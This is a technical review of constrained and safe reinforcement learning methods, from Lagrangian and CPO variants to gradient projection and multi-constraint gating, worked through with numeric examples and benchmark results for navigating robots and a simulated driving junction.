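Ray and colleagues propose ranking any agent that stays within its cost budget above any agent that exceeds it. With a budget of 25, a Doggo robot that lies still therefore outranks one that completes every task at a cost of 26. This makes sense if the budget is a hard requirement, but 25 was a round number chosen for a benchmark.

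### Counting the accidents of training

The last column of the table covers accidents during training, which can be frequent even when the final cost is low. Ray and colleagues count every unsafe step, including those within the budget, because equal costs usually mean equal harm. Averaging the cost over all training steps also makes runs of different lengths easier to compare. With a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps, a run complies on average if its cost rate is at most 0.025 per step.

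At that rate, Point would still accumulate 250,000 unsafe steps over its 10 million. Ray and colleagues admit that the average over a very long run can hide a terrible beginning, and that it does not distinguish a steady cost of 25 from one that alternates between 0 and 50. They conclude that a more basic problem is that algorithms like the ones they tested learn only from fresh experience, so they have to keep having accidents to learn about them. They thought that methods that store past experience or learn a model of the environment were more promising.

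### A budget of zero

Ji, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University have since maintained and extended the benchmark as *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). It includes tasks in which walking robots must stay under a speed limit, and comes with a library of safe learning algorithms.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to the usual budget of 25. They argue that a budget makes sense for wear or battery use, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They regard a positive budget as a setting that researchers tune to get good results and then mistake for the requirement itself. This seems right for collisions with people, though the saturation point of Ray and colleagues fairly describes many lesser harms.

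Setting d to 0 creates new problems for the older algorithms. Cost cannot be negative, so J_C − d cannot be negative either, and a Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. If a few bad batches early in training make the multiplier too large, it stays too large. Its starting value also matters more than before, because a low one permits unsafe behaviour and a high one can make the robot permanently overcautious.

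CPO spends much of its time on steps that only reduce cost. Wagner and colleagues show with a small example why this can lead to a bad policy. A robot that reaches its goal through a narrow doorway, for instance, may sometimes scrape the frame. It could learn to steer better, but the quickest way to reduce the cost is to approach the doorway less often. If every update does that, the robot may never learn to get through.

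Their algorithm, *Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation* or SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only part of the possible cost reduction. Suppose the current cost is 40 and the best policy in the trust region would lower it to 32. With the standard setting of 0.75, the update must reduce the cost by at least 6 of those 8 units, and can use the remaining freedom to improve the reward. The algorithm mixes the step that is best for reward with the step that is best for cost. If the reward step would raise the cost by 4, the mixture is one sixth reward step and five sixths cost step. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version eventually reaches zero cost, if any policy can, and the highest reward available at that cost. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and exact calculations.

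They tested SB-TRPO against ten other algorithms, all with a budget of zero. Each trained for 20 million steps in each of five runs. The results for Point in the crowded Goal task were fairly typical of the harder tasks:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Episodes without any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
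| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

The robot trained with CPO was the safest of these four, but its negative return means it tended to move away from its goals. SB-TRPO did much better at the task with a tolerable loss of safety, but nearly a third of its episodes still included a violation. Since its average cost was 18 per episode, the episodes with violations must have averaged about 56. The robot would still have passed a test with a budget of 25, because that test only limits the average. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when such a policy is deployed. They assume that training happens in simulation and do not try to limit accidents there.

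The experiments also suggest that Lagrangian methods can be erratic. In a speed-limit task with a hopping robot, five TRPO-Lagrangian runs that differed only in their random starting points produced policies that avoided violations in 60% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points between runs. That is about what we would see if three runs were always safe and two never were, so training a single robot this way is quite risky. SB-TRPO was safe in practically every episode of the same task.

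The older methods still performed poorly with a larger cost budget. When Wagner and colleagues raised the budget from 0 to 15, the robots became less safe on the easier tasks and earned little more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but again became clearly less safe.

### Pressure before the limit

Other researchers keep the positive budget and try to stop the robot from running into it at full speed. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, complain that penalties usually begin only after the robot has exceeded its budget, which makes training unstable near the limit. Their algorithm, IP3O, subtracts η times the following quantity from the objective, where x is the expected cost minus the budget:

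x, if x ≥ 0

w(e^(x/w) − 1), if x < 0

(The paper calls w "α".) When the cost is below the budget, this quantity is negative, so the robot receives a small bonus of at most ηw. The bonus shrinks as the cost approaches the budget and turns smoothly into a penalty that grows with the excess. Without the cap, the robot might never leave its starting place, because it would earn more for every further reduction in cost.

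With the fast and slow routes, each extra unit of cost adds 0.12 of reward. If η is 1, the robot will accept more fast trips until the pressure against cost, e^(x/w), also reaches 0.12. This happens 1.1 units below the budget when w = 0.5, but only 0.2 units below when w = 0.1, which leaves little room for errors in the estimates. The designer still has to choose η, but a rough overestimate is enough because η only has to be at least as large as the ideal Lagrange multiplier.

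Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O with a budget of 25 on three groups of tasks: speed-limit tasks, Safety Gymnasium's Goal and Button tasks, and tasks with obstacles and boundaries. They report the lowest violations overall on the first and third groups. On Goal and Button, where they set w to 0.1, they concede that the policy frequently broke its constraint, although it earned much better rewards. In separate experiments with two walking robots, setting w to 0.1 also caused frequent violations, while 0.5 gave the best compliance. Unfortunately, they did not report the navigation tasks at 0.5. They also applied IP3O to several cars in a driving simulator, but there they highlight the cars' combined reward, which was comparable to that of existing methods.

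*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts penalizing cost further from the limit. It uses a *barrier*, a penalty that becomes steeper as the budget runs out. With m units of budget left, each further unit of expected cost incurs a penalty of 1/(τm), where τ is a setting. With τ = 2, the penalty per unit is 0.05 when 10 units remain and 0.5 when one remains. It levels off at 2 just before the limit, because an infinite penalty would make training unstable. On the two-route problem, a robot trained this way would settle at a cost of about 21 and earn 6.5 instead of 7.

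A second component gives the robot a bonus for exploring when it is close to the limit. The bonus is larger for actions that strongly affect future cost. Yang and colleagues say that this does not reward unsafe deviations, but their formula uses the absolute size of the effect. An action that greatly raises the cost can therefore earn as large a bonus as one that greatly lowers it, and only the barrier then distinguishes between them.

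Their main experiment used four walking robots with speed limits. The budgets ranged from 250 to 465, half the cost an unconstrained robot incurred. Over six runs, the proactive method stayed within budget on average for all four robots, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it for three. The difference was greatest for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with a budget of 450. The proactive method earned a reward of 3,747 at a cost of 432 ± 16 (95% confidence interval), and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 3,303 at a cost of 515 ± 294. Another recent algorithm, EPO, also kept all four robots within budget but earned less with each of them.

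These are tests of walking speed, and the evidence on navigation is narrower. Yang and colleagues report that Point and Car robots, driving in circles inside a boundary, stayed below their cost limits throughout learning. They tested generalisation with new random seeds, which is a weaker test than an unfamiliar environment. They also claim to prove that their method always accumulates fewer violations than Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows without limit. This can't be true of every task, because if the budget is so high that neither method exceeds it, both have zero violations.

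### A guarantee for every update

*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) aims for every policy the robot uses during training to satisfy the constraints. It notes that an exact CPO update would achieve this but takes too much computation, and that the usual approximation can violate the constraint.

Their method limits the predicted rise in cost from a single update to a fraction of the remaining budget, so the limit shrinks as the robot uses up its budget. Within that limit, the method looks for the step closest to the one that would be best for reward. The prediction also accounts for curvature, which caused the small error in the corner-cutting example. The robot in that example had 5 units of its 25-unit budget left. If each update may use a fifth of the remainder, the next policy will cost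 at most 21 and the one after that at most 21.8. The robot can approach 25 but will not cross it as long as the estimates are accurate.

Because the estimates come from a limited number of episodes, the guarantee holds only with a probability that the designer chooses. With one constraint, the probability that all policies over H updates are safe is at least 1 − 2Hδ, where δ is the allowed chance of a bad estimate. A smaller δ requires more episodes. The theorem also requires the starting policy to be safe or only slightly over the limit.

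The theorem can require a very large number of episodes. A Point robot in the experiments of Ray and colleagues went through about 333 updates. For 99% confidence that none of them produces an unsafe policy, δ must be about 0.000015. If the discounted cost of an episode can be as high as 100 and the robot has enough budget left to tolerate an error of 5 in the estimates, the theorem's condition on the cost estimate requires about 9,400 episodes per update, compared with the 30 that Ray and colleagues used. A similar condition on the estimated gradients requires a number of episodes that grows at least in proportion to the number of weights in the policy, which for a neural network can be many thousands.

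These are worst-case figures, and the method can reuse episodes from earlier policies, so it may work with far less data than the theorem requires. Mestres and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods in simulations of a navigation task and of a cart balancing a pole. But the guarantee does not apply when the method is trained with less data. The theorem also limits only the expected cost, and the coin-tossing robot would satisfy that limit. To limit the probability of an accident instead, Mestres and colleagues suggest a different cost function, which assigns a cost to every step outside a safe region, with a budget close to zero.

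## When the step that earns reward also raises danger

A Lagrange multiplier depends on the costs of past batches. Other methods check each policy update before applying it. They estimate whether an update meant to increase reward would also increase cost, and alter it if so.

Suppose the delivery robot's policy has only two weights. Raising the first makes the robot pass closer to people, and raising the second makes it drive faster across empty floor. Both changes save the same amount of time, but only the first raises the cost. The reward gradient is then g_r = (1, 1) and the cost gradient is g_c = (1, 0), where each entry gives the change in expected reward or cost per unit increase in one weight.

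To predict how a small step changes the reward or the cost, we multiply the step by that quantity's gradient, entry by entry, and add the results. If the reward gradient g_r is (1, 1) and the cost gradient g_c is (1, 0), a step of (1, 1), in some small unit, follows the reward gradient. It changes the reward by 1×1 + 1×1 = 2 and the cost by 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. The second sum is the *inner product* of the two gradients, written g_r·g_c. The usual test for a reward-cost conflict is whether this product is positive, because the gradients are then less than 90° apart and a small step along the reward gradient raises the cost.

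### Taking turns

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, proposed a simple method that does not use the angle. After each batch, the algorithm estimates the average cost. If this is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the algorithm uses the next update only to increase reward. Otherwise, it uses the update only to reduce cost. If the robot has broken several constraints, the algorithm picks any one of them and reduces that cost. CRPO can switch between the two kinds of update as soon as the estimated cost crosses the threshold, without waiting for a Lagrange multiplier to adjust.

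The problem arises near the cost limit. Suppose the robot has a cost of 25, exactly its budget, and the tolerance is 0.5. A reward step of (1, 1) raises the cost to 26. The next update must reduce cost, so it is (−1, 0), which brings the cost back to 25. After two batches, the robot has learned to pass closer to people and then unlearned it, and has gained only speed on empty floor. With a reward gradient of (3, 1), it would need three cost steps to undo each reward step, and three out of four policies would be over the limit.

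Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this back-and-forth near the limit. It eventually reaches a solution, at least in this example, but it wastes experience and produces many policies that are slightly too dangerous.

Xu and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and the excess over budget both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, so quadrupling the updates halves the bound. The theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check during training, and it requires accurate estimates of reward and cost. It covers small problems with a separate table entry for every state and action, and one kind of two-layer neural network. The network adds an error that shrinks inversely with the eighth root of its width, so halving that error takes a network 256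 times as wide.

The experiments used a cart balancing a pole and a two-link swinging arm, each with two constraints. Neither task involves navigating around obstacles. Over ten runs, CRPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit, while a carefully tuned Lagrangian method tended to enforce the constraints too strongly or too weakly.

### Removing the part that adds cost

The net result of CRPO's two updates was a step of (0, 1). *Gradient projection* finds this step directly, by subtracting from the reward gradient its component along the cost gradient:

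g_r − (g_r·g_c / |g_c|²) g_c = (1, 1) − 1 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

A Lagrangian update follows g_r − λg_c, so we can compare the two:

| Update | Step | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | (1, 1) | +2 | +1 |
| Lagrangian, λ = 1 | (0, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| Lagrangian, λ = 2 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Projection | (0, 1) | +1 | 0 |

Projection is equivalent to a Lagrangian step whose multiplier is recalculated from the two gradients at each update. At λ = 2, the update makes the robot keep further from people and drive faster elsewhere, with no net gain in reward. This would be wasteful at a cost of 5, but it is sensible when the robot is well over its cost budget.

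The sign convention for the cost gradient varies between these papers. In this report, g_c points towards higher cost, so a positive inner product with the reward gradient means conflict. Gu and colleagues define g_c to point towards lower cost, so the gradients conflict when the angle between them exceeds 90°. In our example, their g_c would be (−1, 0), at 135° to the reward gradient. Both conventions identify the same conflict, but combining one paper's formula with another's gradient reverses the test.

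Projection comes from research on networks that learn several tasks at once, where Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced it as PCGrad in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They hypothesise that conflicting gradients do damage when one is also much larger than the other and the objective curves sharply, because the optimiser then overestimates the gain on one task and underestimates the loss on the other. Conflict alone is not harmful, they say, since the average gradient still points the right way for the combined objective. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step. It also notes that PCGrad works well in practice only if it handles the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the "conflicting" part may not always be right.

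Gu and colleagues adapted projection to safety in an algorithm called PCRPO. They replace CRPO's sharp switch with a band that extends above and below the budget by an amount they call *slack*. With a budget of 25 and a slack of 20 on each side, the algorithm only reduces cost when cost is above 45 and only pursues reward when cost is below 5. In between, each update serves both aims. If the gradients conflict, the algorithm projects each one so that it no longer works against the other, then averages the results.

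In our example, the projected reward gradient is (0, 1) and the projected cost-reducing gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). Their average is (−0.25, 0.75), which raises the reward by 0.5 and lowers the cost by 0.25. Averaging (1, 1) and (−1, 0) without projection gives (0, 0.5), which also raises the reward by 0.5 but leaves the cost unchanged.

The best reason given here for projection is that a small enough step along the projected average improves both objectives, unless the gradients are exactly opposed. One reason Gu and colleagues give is weaker. They claim that projection never shortens the averaged step when the gradients conflict, but this is false for some gradients of very different lengths, such as (10, 0) and (−1, 1), and a longer step isn't necessarily better.

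The tests of PCRPO used simulated walking robots, with costs for excessive speed and, in some tasks, for falling over or bending joints too far. PCRPO earned more reward than CRPO at a lower cost. When the slack was narrowed to zero during training, the cost settled at the limit. But in the comparisons with CRPO, optimisation for safety did not begin until step 640,000, to encourage exploration, so we can learn little from the results about accidents during learning. None of the tasks was navigation.

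### Shortening the step instead of turning it

Liu, Mohit and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, a short student abstract, keep CRPO's rule for a robot that is over budget but add a check for one that is within it. The check predicts how much a full reward step would change the cost, including the effect of curvature:

g_c·g_r + ½ g_rᵀHg_r

H is the *Hessian* of the cost, a table of second derivatives that describes how the cost gradient itself changes. If the prediction is positive, the algorithm multiplies the reward step by

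k = −2 (g_c·g_r) / (g_rᵀHg_r)

which makes the predicted change in cost zero.

Suppose g_c·g_r is 1 and the curvature term g_rᵀHg_r is 2. The predicted change in cost is 1 + ½·2 = 2, so the algorithm calculates k = −1 and the update runs directly against the reward gradient. This leaves the predicted cost unchanged, but skipping the update would do the same without losing reward. The published algorithm caps k at 1 but sets no lower limit.

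The formula does work when the cost falls at first and curvature later pushes it back up. With an inner product of −1 and a curvature of 4, k is ½, and the robot stops where the cost has returned to its starting value. But a conflict in the ordinary sense means a positive inner product, and there are two ways this can go:

- If the curvature is positive, k is always negative and the robot retreats.
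- If the curvature is negative and the check still predicts a rise, k is always above 1. The cap reduces it to 1, so the robot takes the full step that the check had just flagged.

With a lower limit of zero, the robot would stand still instead of retreating. Rescaling the step (1, 1) changes both weights equally, so it can never produce the harmless step (0, 1).

The retreat also does not depend on how much budget is left. A robot with a cost of 5 and a budget of 25 could take some extra risk and stay within budget, but CAPO would still make it give up reward. With the small step sizes used in practice, such an update lowers both reward and cost.

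Liu and colleagues ran one test, comparing CAPO with CPO on Safety Gym's Point robot in the Goal task with a budget of 25. CPO stayed over the budget even after training had settled, and CAPO exceeded it less often. CPO earned more reward throughout, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the constraint leaving the robot with fewer acceptable actions. If their code follows the published algorithm, the reversed steps may be another reason. The test did not include CRPO, whose oscillation CAPO is meant to fix.

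### Steering towards the limit

Projection keeps the cost roughly where it is, whether that is 5 or 40, so something else has to decide where it should be. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a second component that pulls the cost towards the budget from either side. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

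projected reward gradient − ηδ g_c/|g_c|

where δ is the expected cost minus the budget and η sets the strength of the pull. With η = 0.1 and a budget of 25, a robot at a cost of 20 takes the step (0.5, 1), which raises the reward by 1.5 and the cost by 0.5. A robot at a cost of 30 takes the step (−0.5, 1), which raises the reward by 0.5 and lowers the cost by 0.5. These are Lagrangian steps with multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5.

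A theorem from Fan and colleagues supports deliberately raising the cost. If every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the cost limit, the best permitted policy reaches that limit exactly. If it stayed below the limit, the robot could gain more reward by occasionally following one of the highest-reward policies while remaining within the limit, much as the coin-tossing robot mixes its fast and slow routes.

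Suppose instead that passing close to people slows the robot down, so that g_r is (−1, 1). The plain reward step would then add 2 to the reward and subtract 1 from the cost. At a cost of 20, the boundary-seeking update is still (0.5, 1), which adds only 0.5 to the reward and 0.5 to the cost. Its implied multiplier is −1.5, so the update in effect rewards the robot for danger. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier can be negative. Under their assumptions, the ideal algorithm always brings the cost to the budget, even if the best policy would have stayed below it. If a designer set a generous budget as a precaution, the robot would learn to use all of it.

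The proofs assume exact gradients and a cost gradient that never comes close to zero. The second assumption rules out a collision budget of zero, because a policy that never collides has the minimum cost and therefore a cost gradient of zero. With a suitable step size, the average squared distance from the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. The typical distance is the square root of that, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many updates. The robot's cost can approach the budget from above, so the proofs do not guarantee safety during training. If the weights converge, they do so at a point where the cost equals the budget and no small change can raise the reward without changing the cost. Fan and colleagues state that the theorems do not cover the version they ran, which rescales the gradients and estimates them from batches.

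That version earned more reward on the Point robot's Goal task than CRPO or ESPO, a newer method that also combines the two gradients. It kept the cost near the limit, while the other two settled well below it. Fan and colleagues add that one task does not establish a general ranking. They score each method by its distance from the limit, so a cost of 26 counts as no worse than 24. If the cost counts collisions, the robots trained with CRPO and ESPO were safer.

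### Reducing risk at every step

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its algorithm, CCPO, is designed to keep reducing risk rather than stay within a risk budget.

One approach replaces expected cost with an estimate of whether the policy is heading for a violation. In the simplest version, a state's risk is γᴺ, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, the risk is 0.90 if the violation is 10 steps away, 0.37 if it is 100 steps away, and zero if it never happens. A car that can no longer stop in time therefore has a high risk before it hits anything. The full version also gives more weight to more severe violations.

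CCPO projects the reward and risk gradients in the same way as PCRPO, but gives more weight to whichever was originally shorter. Otherwise a large reward gradient could dominate the update simply because of its scale. In our example the step is about (−0.29, 0.71), which raises the reward by 0.41 and lowers the risk by 0.29. (The "cone" of the title is the set of all positive combinations of the two projected gradients.)

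Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, every update made when the reward and risk gradients conflict raises the reward and lowers the risk. The predicted improvements are proportional to the squared sine of the angle between the gradients. This factor is 0.5 at 135° but only 0.03 at 170°, close to exact opposition (180°). When the gradients are almost opposed, the algorithm follows only the risk gradient.

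Under a second theorem, the policy reaches nearly the lowest achievable risk in a finite number of updates and stays there. The theorem assumes that the risk gradient is small only when the risk is already close to its minimum. This excludes a robot that could be much safer but cannot get there through small improvements, and I think a designer would worry about that case most.

In the first experiment, a car had to brake for a stationary obstacle, a problem simple enough that the best possible policy could be calculated. CCPO stopped in time from all 15 starting combinations of speed and distance, and its driving cost was on average 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped every time, but its driving cost was 39.44% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian and two other constrained methods failed from at least one starting combination.

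Hao and colleagues then compared nine algorithms on four Goal tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The table shows five of the algorithms. Each cell gives the episode violation rate followed by the return, averaged over the last tenth of training across five runs. FRI is an earlier method that also estimates how soon a violation will occur but does not project gradients.

| Algorithm | Point | Car | Doggo | Racecar |
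|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9%, 23.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.5%, 13.9 |
| PCRPO | 42.8%, 22.0 | 11.9%, 24.9 | 16.8%, 8.8 | 6.6%, 15.2 |
| CPO | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 26.1%, 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5%, 19.3 | 48.5%, 25.8 | 3.3%, 21.9 | 17.6%, 3.3 |
| FRI | 4.8%, 18.1 | 6.6%, 30.7 | 8.3%, 10.1 | 83.6%, 25.9 |

CCPO's results are impressive, but they are weak evidence for gradient projection. PCRPO also projects its gradients, yet with Doggo it did worse on both measures than PPO-Lagrangian, which ignores the angle, and with Point it was only slightly safer. FRI matched CCPO's violation rate with Point without any projection, although it failed badly with Racecar. The risk estimate may therefore account for much of CCPO's advantage. Hao and colleagues report no run that combines their risk estimate with an ordinary update, or their update with an ordinary cost,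 so we can't separate the two effects. Also, a method with a positive budget only has to stay within that budget, not eliminate violations.

### Can the robot measure the angle?

A single step can improve both reward and safety even when their gradients conflict. PCRPO and CCPO can both find such a step in our example. A trade-off begins only where the reward and cost gradients point in exactly the same direction, so that every small change that raises the reward also raises the cost. If both gradients are (1, 0), for instance, projection leaves the zero vector.

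A robot that estimates its gradients from a batch of episodes will rarely see them exactly opposed. Yu and colleagues note that in multi-task learning, PCGrad can in theory get stuck where two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but noise in the estimates makes this unlikely. They regard this as good news, but for a navigating robot the noise is a problem. When the robot can no longer improve one objective without worsening the other, the estimates will still show a way to do so, and the robot will follow it.

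Noise also weakens projection when the reward step does raise cost. Suppose the true reward and cost gradients are equally long and 45° apart, and the error in each estimate is three times as long as the gradient itself. In a network with many weights, independent errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the true gradients. The measured angle is then about 86°, so the estimated gradients hardly seem to conflict. Projection therefore removes only about a tenth of the cost increase and leaves the rest in the update.

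In practice the errors are not independent, because both estimates come from the same episodes. A few unlucky episodes can make the gradients appear to conflict when they don't, or hide a real conflict. Gu and colleagues warn of a related bias, which arises because the algorithm calculates its weights from the same noisy gradients it then combines. They cite earlier work showing that this bias can prevent convergence, and they address it by making the estimates accurate enough. Hao and colleagues likewise assume that the errors vanish. The number of episodes that the theorem of Mestres and colleagues requires suggests how much data such accuracy could take.

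Researchers could check an estimate directly by running the updated policy for a large batch of episodes and comparing the change in cost with the prediction. Learning curves can't replace this check, because an algorithm can reach a low cost even when its predictions for many individual updates are wrong.

Even a perfect estimate would describe only an average. An update might make the robot safer in open spaces and more dangerous at doorways without changing the expected cost. The angle would then be 90° and the algorithm would detect no conflict. In a building with more doorways, the same update would raise the expected cost, and a robot that had finished training elsewhere could not undo it.

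## A car between a cyclist, a tailgater and a neighbour

A car can usually resolve a conflict between speed and safety by slowing down, but sometimes slowing down is dangerous. Lian and colleagues built such a situation in the CARLA simulator and compared nine ways of training a car to handle it, including their own, BAP-SRL.

### One junction and three hazards

The car approaches a crossroads with traffic lights, where it must go straight on, turn left or turn right. A cyclist waits until the car is 25 metres away, then rushes across against the red light (40% of the time), gives way (30%), or appears to give way and rushes across after a short pause (30%). A second car follows 1 metre behind, and a third drives alongside and may change lanes at any time. At 13 km/h, a typical speed in the tests, the driver behind has 0.28 seconds to react if the car in front brakes hard. If it swerves instead,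 it may hit the car alongside.

Each of these three road users has two costs, which makes six constraints. The collision cost is 50, and the near-miss cost builds up whenever the estimated time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. The budget for each kind of collision is 0.1, which without discounting allows one collision in 500 journeys. The reward also contains a collision penalty of 100, as large as the bonus for arriving, so even the algorithms without constraints were penalised for crashing.

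### How safety gradients cancel

PPO-Lagrangian gives each constraint its own multiplier, adds up the weighted cost gradients and moves the policy in the opposite direction. Suppose that a policy has two weights. Raising the first makes the car brake harder when the cyclist appears, and raising the second makes it slow down earlier on the approach. Harder braking lowers the cyclist cost and raises the rear-collision cost, while slowing down early lowers both:

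cyclist cost gradient = (−1, −0.5)

rear-collision cost gradient = (1, −0.5)

If both multipliers are 1, the safety part of the update is (0, 1). The two demands about braking cancel, so the car learns nothing about how hard to brake. If the policy had only the first weight, it would learn nothing about safety. Lian and colleagues call this gradient cancellation and blame it for policies that freeze or oscillate.

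As evidence of conflict, Lian and colleagues report the *cosine similarity* between pairs of constraint gradients, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the example it is −0.6. The similarity of some pairs frequently fell below zero while PPO-Lagrangian was training. This shows that the constraints conflicted, but not that the cancellation did any harm. In the example, the instruction to slow down early remains after the cancellation, and a good driver would probably do the same. Lian and colleagues report the similarity only for PPO-Lagrangian, so it is unclear whether their own method reduces the conflict.

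### Listening to one constraint at a time

An earlier method, GradS, deals with opposing gradients by ignoring some of them. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) concede that conflicting constraints are "not inherently problematic", since averaging their gradients should in principle lead to the best policy. But they worry that a robot may get stuck near its starting behaviour during training, because the conflicting gradients push it back whenever it tries something else. Constraints that agree can also cause trouble. If a speed limit and a boundary both require the robot to slow down, the same demand counts twice and the robot becomes overcautious.

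At each update, GradS does the following:

1. It shuffles the constraints and keeps the first.
2. It goes through the others and keeps each one, unless its gradient points in nearly the same or nearly the opposite direction to one already kept.
3. It picks one of the kept gradients at random and ignores the rest.
4. It multiplies this gradient by the fraction of constraints that it kept.

In the braking example, if −0.6 counts as a conflict, GradS keeps whichever gradient comes first and halves it. The safety update is then (0.5, 0.25) half the time and (−0.5, 0.25) the other half. The average is (0, 0.25), which has the same direction as PPO-Lagrangian's update but is a quarter as long. The main difference is that GradS swings randomly between harder and softer braking, which Yao and colleagues welcome as a form of exploration. GradS also pushes less strongly towards safety, at least until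 the multipliers have grown enough to compensate.

Yao and colleagues tested GradS on simulated robots with up to three types of constraint: avoid boundaries or obstacles, stay below a maximum speed and stay above a minimum speed. They compared it with three other ways of handling several constraints in a Lagrangian algorithm. The first uses all the constraints equally, the second, a variant of CRPO, picks one at random, and the third, Min-Max, uses only the one the robot violates most. The table shows the results for a Car robot with all three constraints. Each cost is for the worst-violated constraint, scaled so that the budget is 1. The Circle figures are averages over four base algorithms, and the Goal figures come from PPO-Lagrangian alone.

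| Method | Circle: reward | Circle: cost | Goal: reward | Goal: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradS | 197 | 0.72 | 2.2 | 0.98 |
| All constraints | 22 | 2.94 | −2.2 | 1.28 |
| One at random (CRPO variant) | 213 | 1.44 | 9.8 | 1.93 |
| Min-Max | 5 | 2.73 | −1.2 | 1.63 |

Only GradS stayed within budget on average, and its reward on Circle was nearly as high as that of the unsafe CRPO variant. The results were less encouraging on Goal, the task closer to navigation. GradS scored only 2.2 there, compared with 30.6 without the minimum speed, so the robot hardly did its task. *CORMA* (2026), a later paper on learning from recorded data, suggests that methods of this kind may also transfer poorly to combinations of budgets not seen in training.

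### A gate on each constraint

BAP-SRL keeps all the constraints and turns each one up or down from moment to moment. "BAP" stands for Bayesian adaptive priority. For every constraint at every recorded time step, the algorithm calculates a gate w between 0 and 1, and multiplies that constraint's part of the update by w as well as by its multiplier λ. With the published settings, and leaving out a tiny constant, the gate is

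w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = ln λ + ρ + 3Δ

The first two terms of x are the *prior*, the constraint's importance before the algorithm accounts for the current situation. A large λ means the car has had trouble keeping to this budget. The designers set ρ, a fixed priority, to 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the car alongside and −2 for the car behind.

Δ is the evidence from the current moment, and it is the sum of two parts. The first is one hundredth of any amount by which the immediate cost exceeds the budget. The second is the *cost advantage*, which is how much more future cost that constraint's critic estimates will follow from this action than from the policy's usual behaviour. For near misses, the first part is nearly always zero because it compares the cost of a single step with a budget for the whole journey. Until the car hits something, the evidence therefore comes almost entirely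 from the critics.

Suppose λ is 1 for both the cyclist and the car behind. The car keeps going when the cyclist appears, and the critic predicts that this will add 0.5 to the cyclist cost. Then x = 0 + 0 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and w = 0.82. If an action added 0.5 to the rear-collision cost instead, x would be −0.5 and w would be 0.38.

The gates can break a tie between the two dangers. Suppose that braking hard lowers the cyclist cost by 0.5 and raises the rear-collision cost by 0.5, while driving on does the reverse. The last two columns show how much the safety costs add to or subtract from each action in the update, before both are scaled by the same factor.

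| Action | Cyclist gate | Rear gate | Score without gates | Score with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Keep going | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.39 |

Without gates, the car has no reason to prefer either action. The gate opens when an action raises a cost and closes when an action lowers one, so the car gets little credit for protecting one road user at another's expense. It therefore learns to avoid both actions, especially the one that endangers the cyclist. An action that leaves both costs unchanged, perhaps moderate braking, scores 0, which is higher than the score of either alternative.

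Lian and colleagues describe w as the probability that a constraint is currently critical, but they define the prior and the evidence by formula and never check them against a record of which constraints were critical. w is therefore better understood as a reasonable weighting rule than as a tested probability. The fixed priorities also have less influence as the multipliers grow. If Δ is 0, the gate is 0.50 for the cyclist and 0.12 for the car behind when λ is 1, but 0.91 and 0.58 when λ is 10.

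### The results

Lian and colleagues trained for 4 million steps, or about 55 hours of simulated driving. The table leaves out two of the nine methods, TRPO and CUP, which had collision rates of 30.5% and 34.34%. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as rough driving.

| Method | Any collision | Cyclist | Car behind | Car alongside | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
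| PPO | 44% | 36% | 0% | 8% | 4.00 |
| CPO | 34.29% | 21.43% | 4.29% | 8.57% | 2.55 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23% | 16% | 6% | 1% | 3.29 |
| with Min-Max | 26.26% | 11.11% | 2.02% | 13.13% | 3.35 |
| with CRPO | 16.5% | 9% | 1% | 6.5% | 3.33 |
| with GradS | 46% | 30% | 0% | 16% | 3.92 |
| BAP-SRL | 9% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4.66 |

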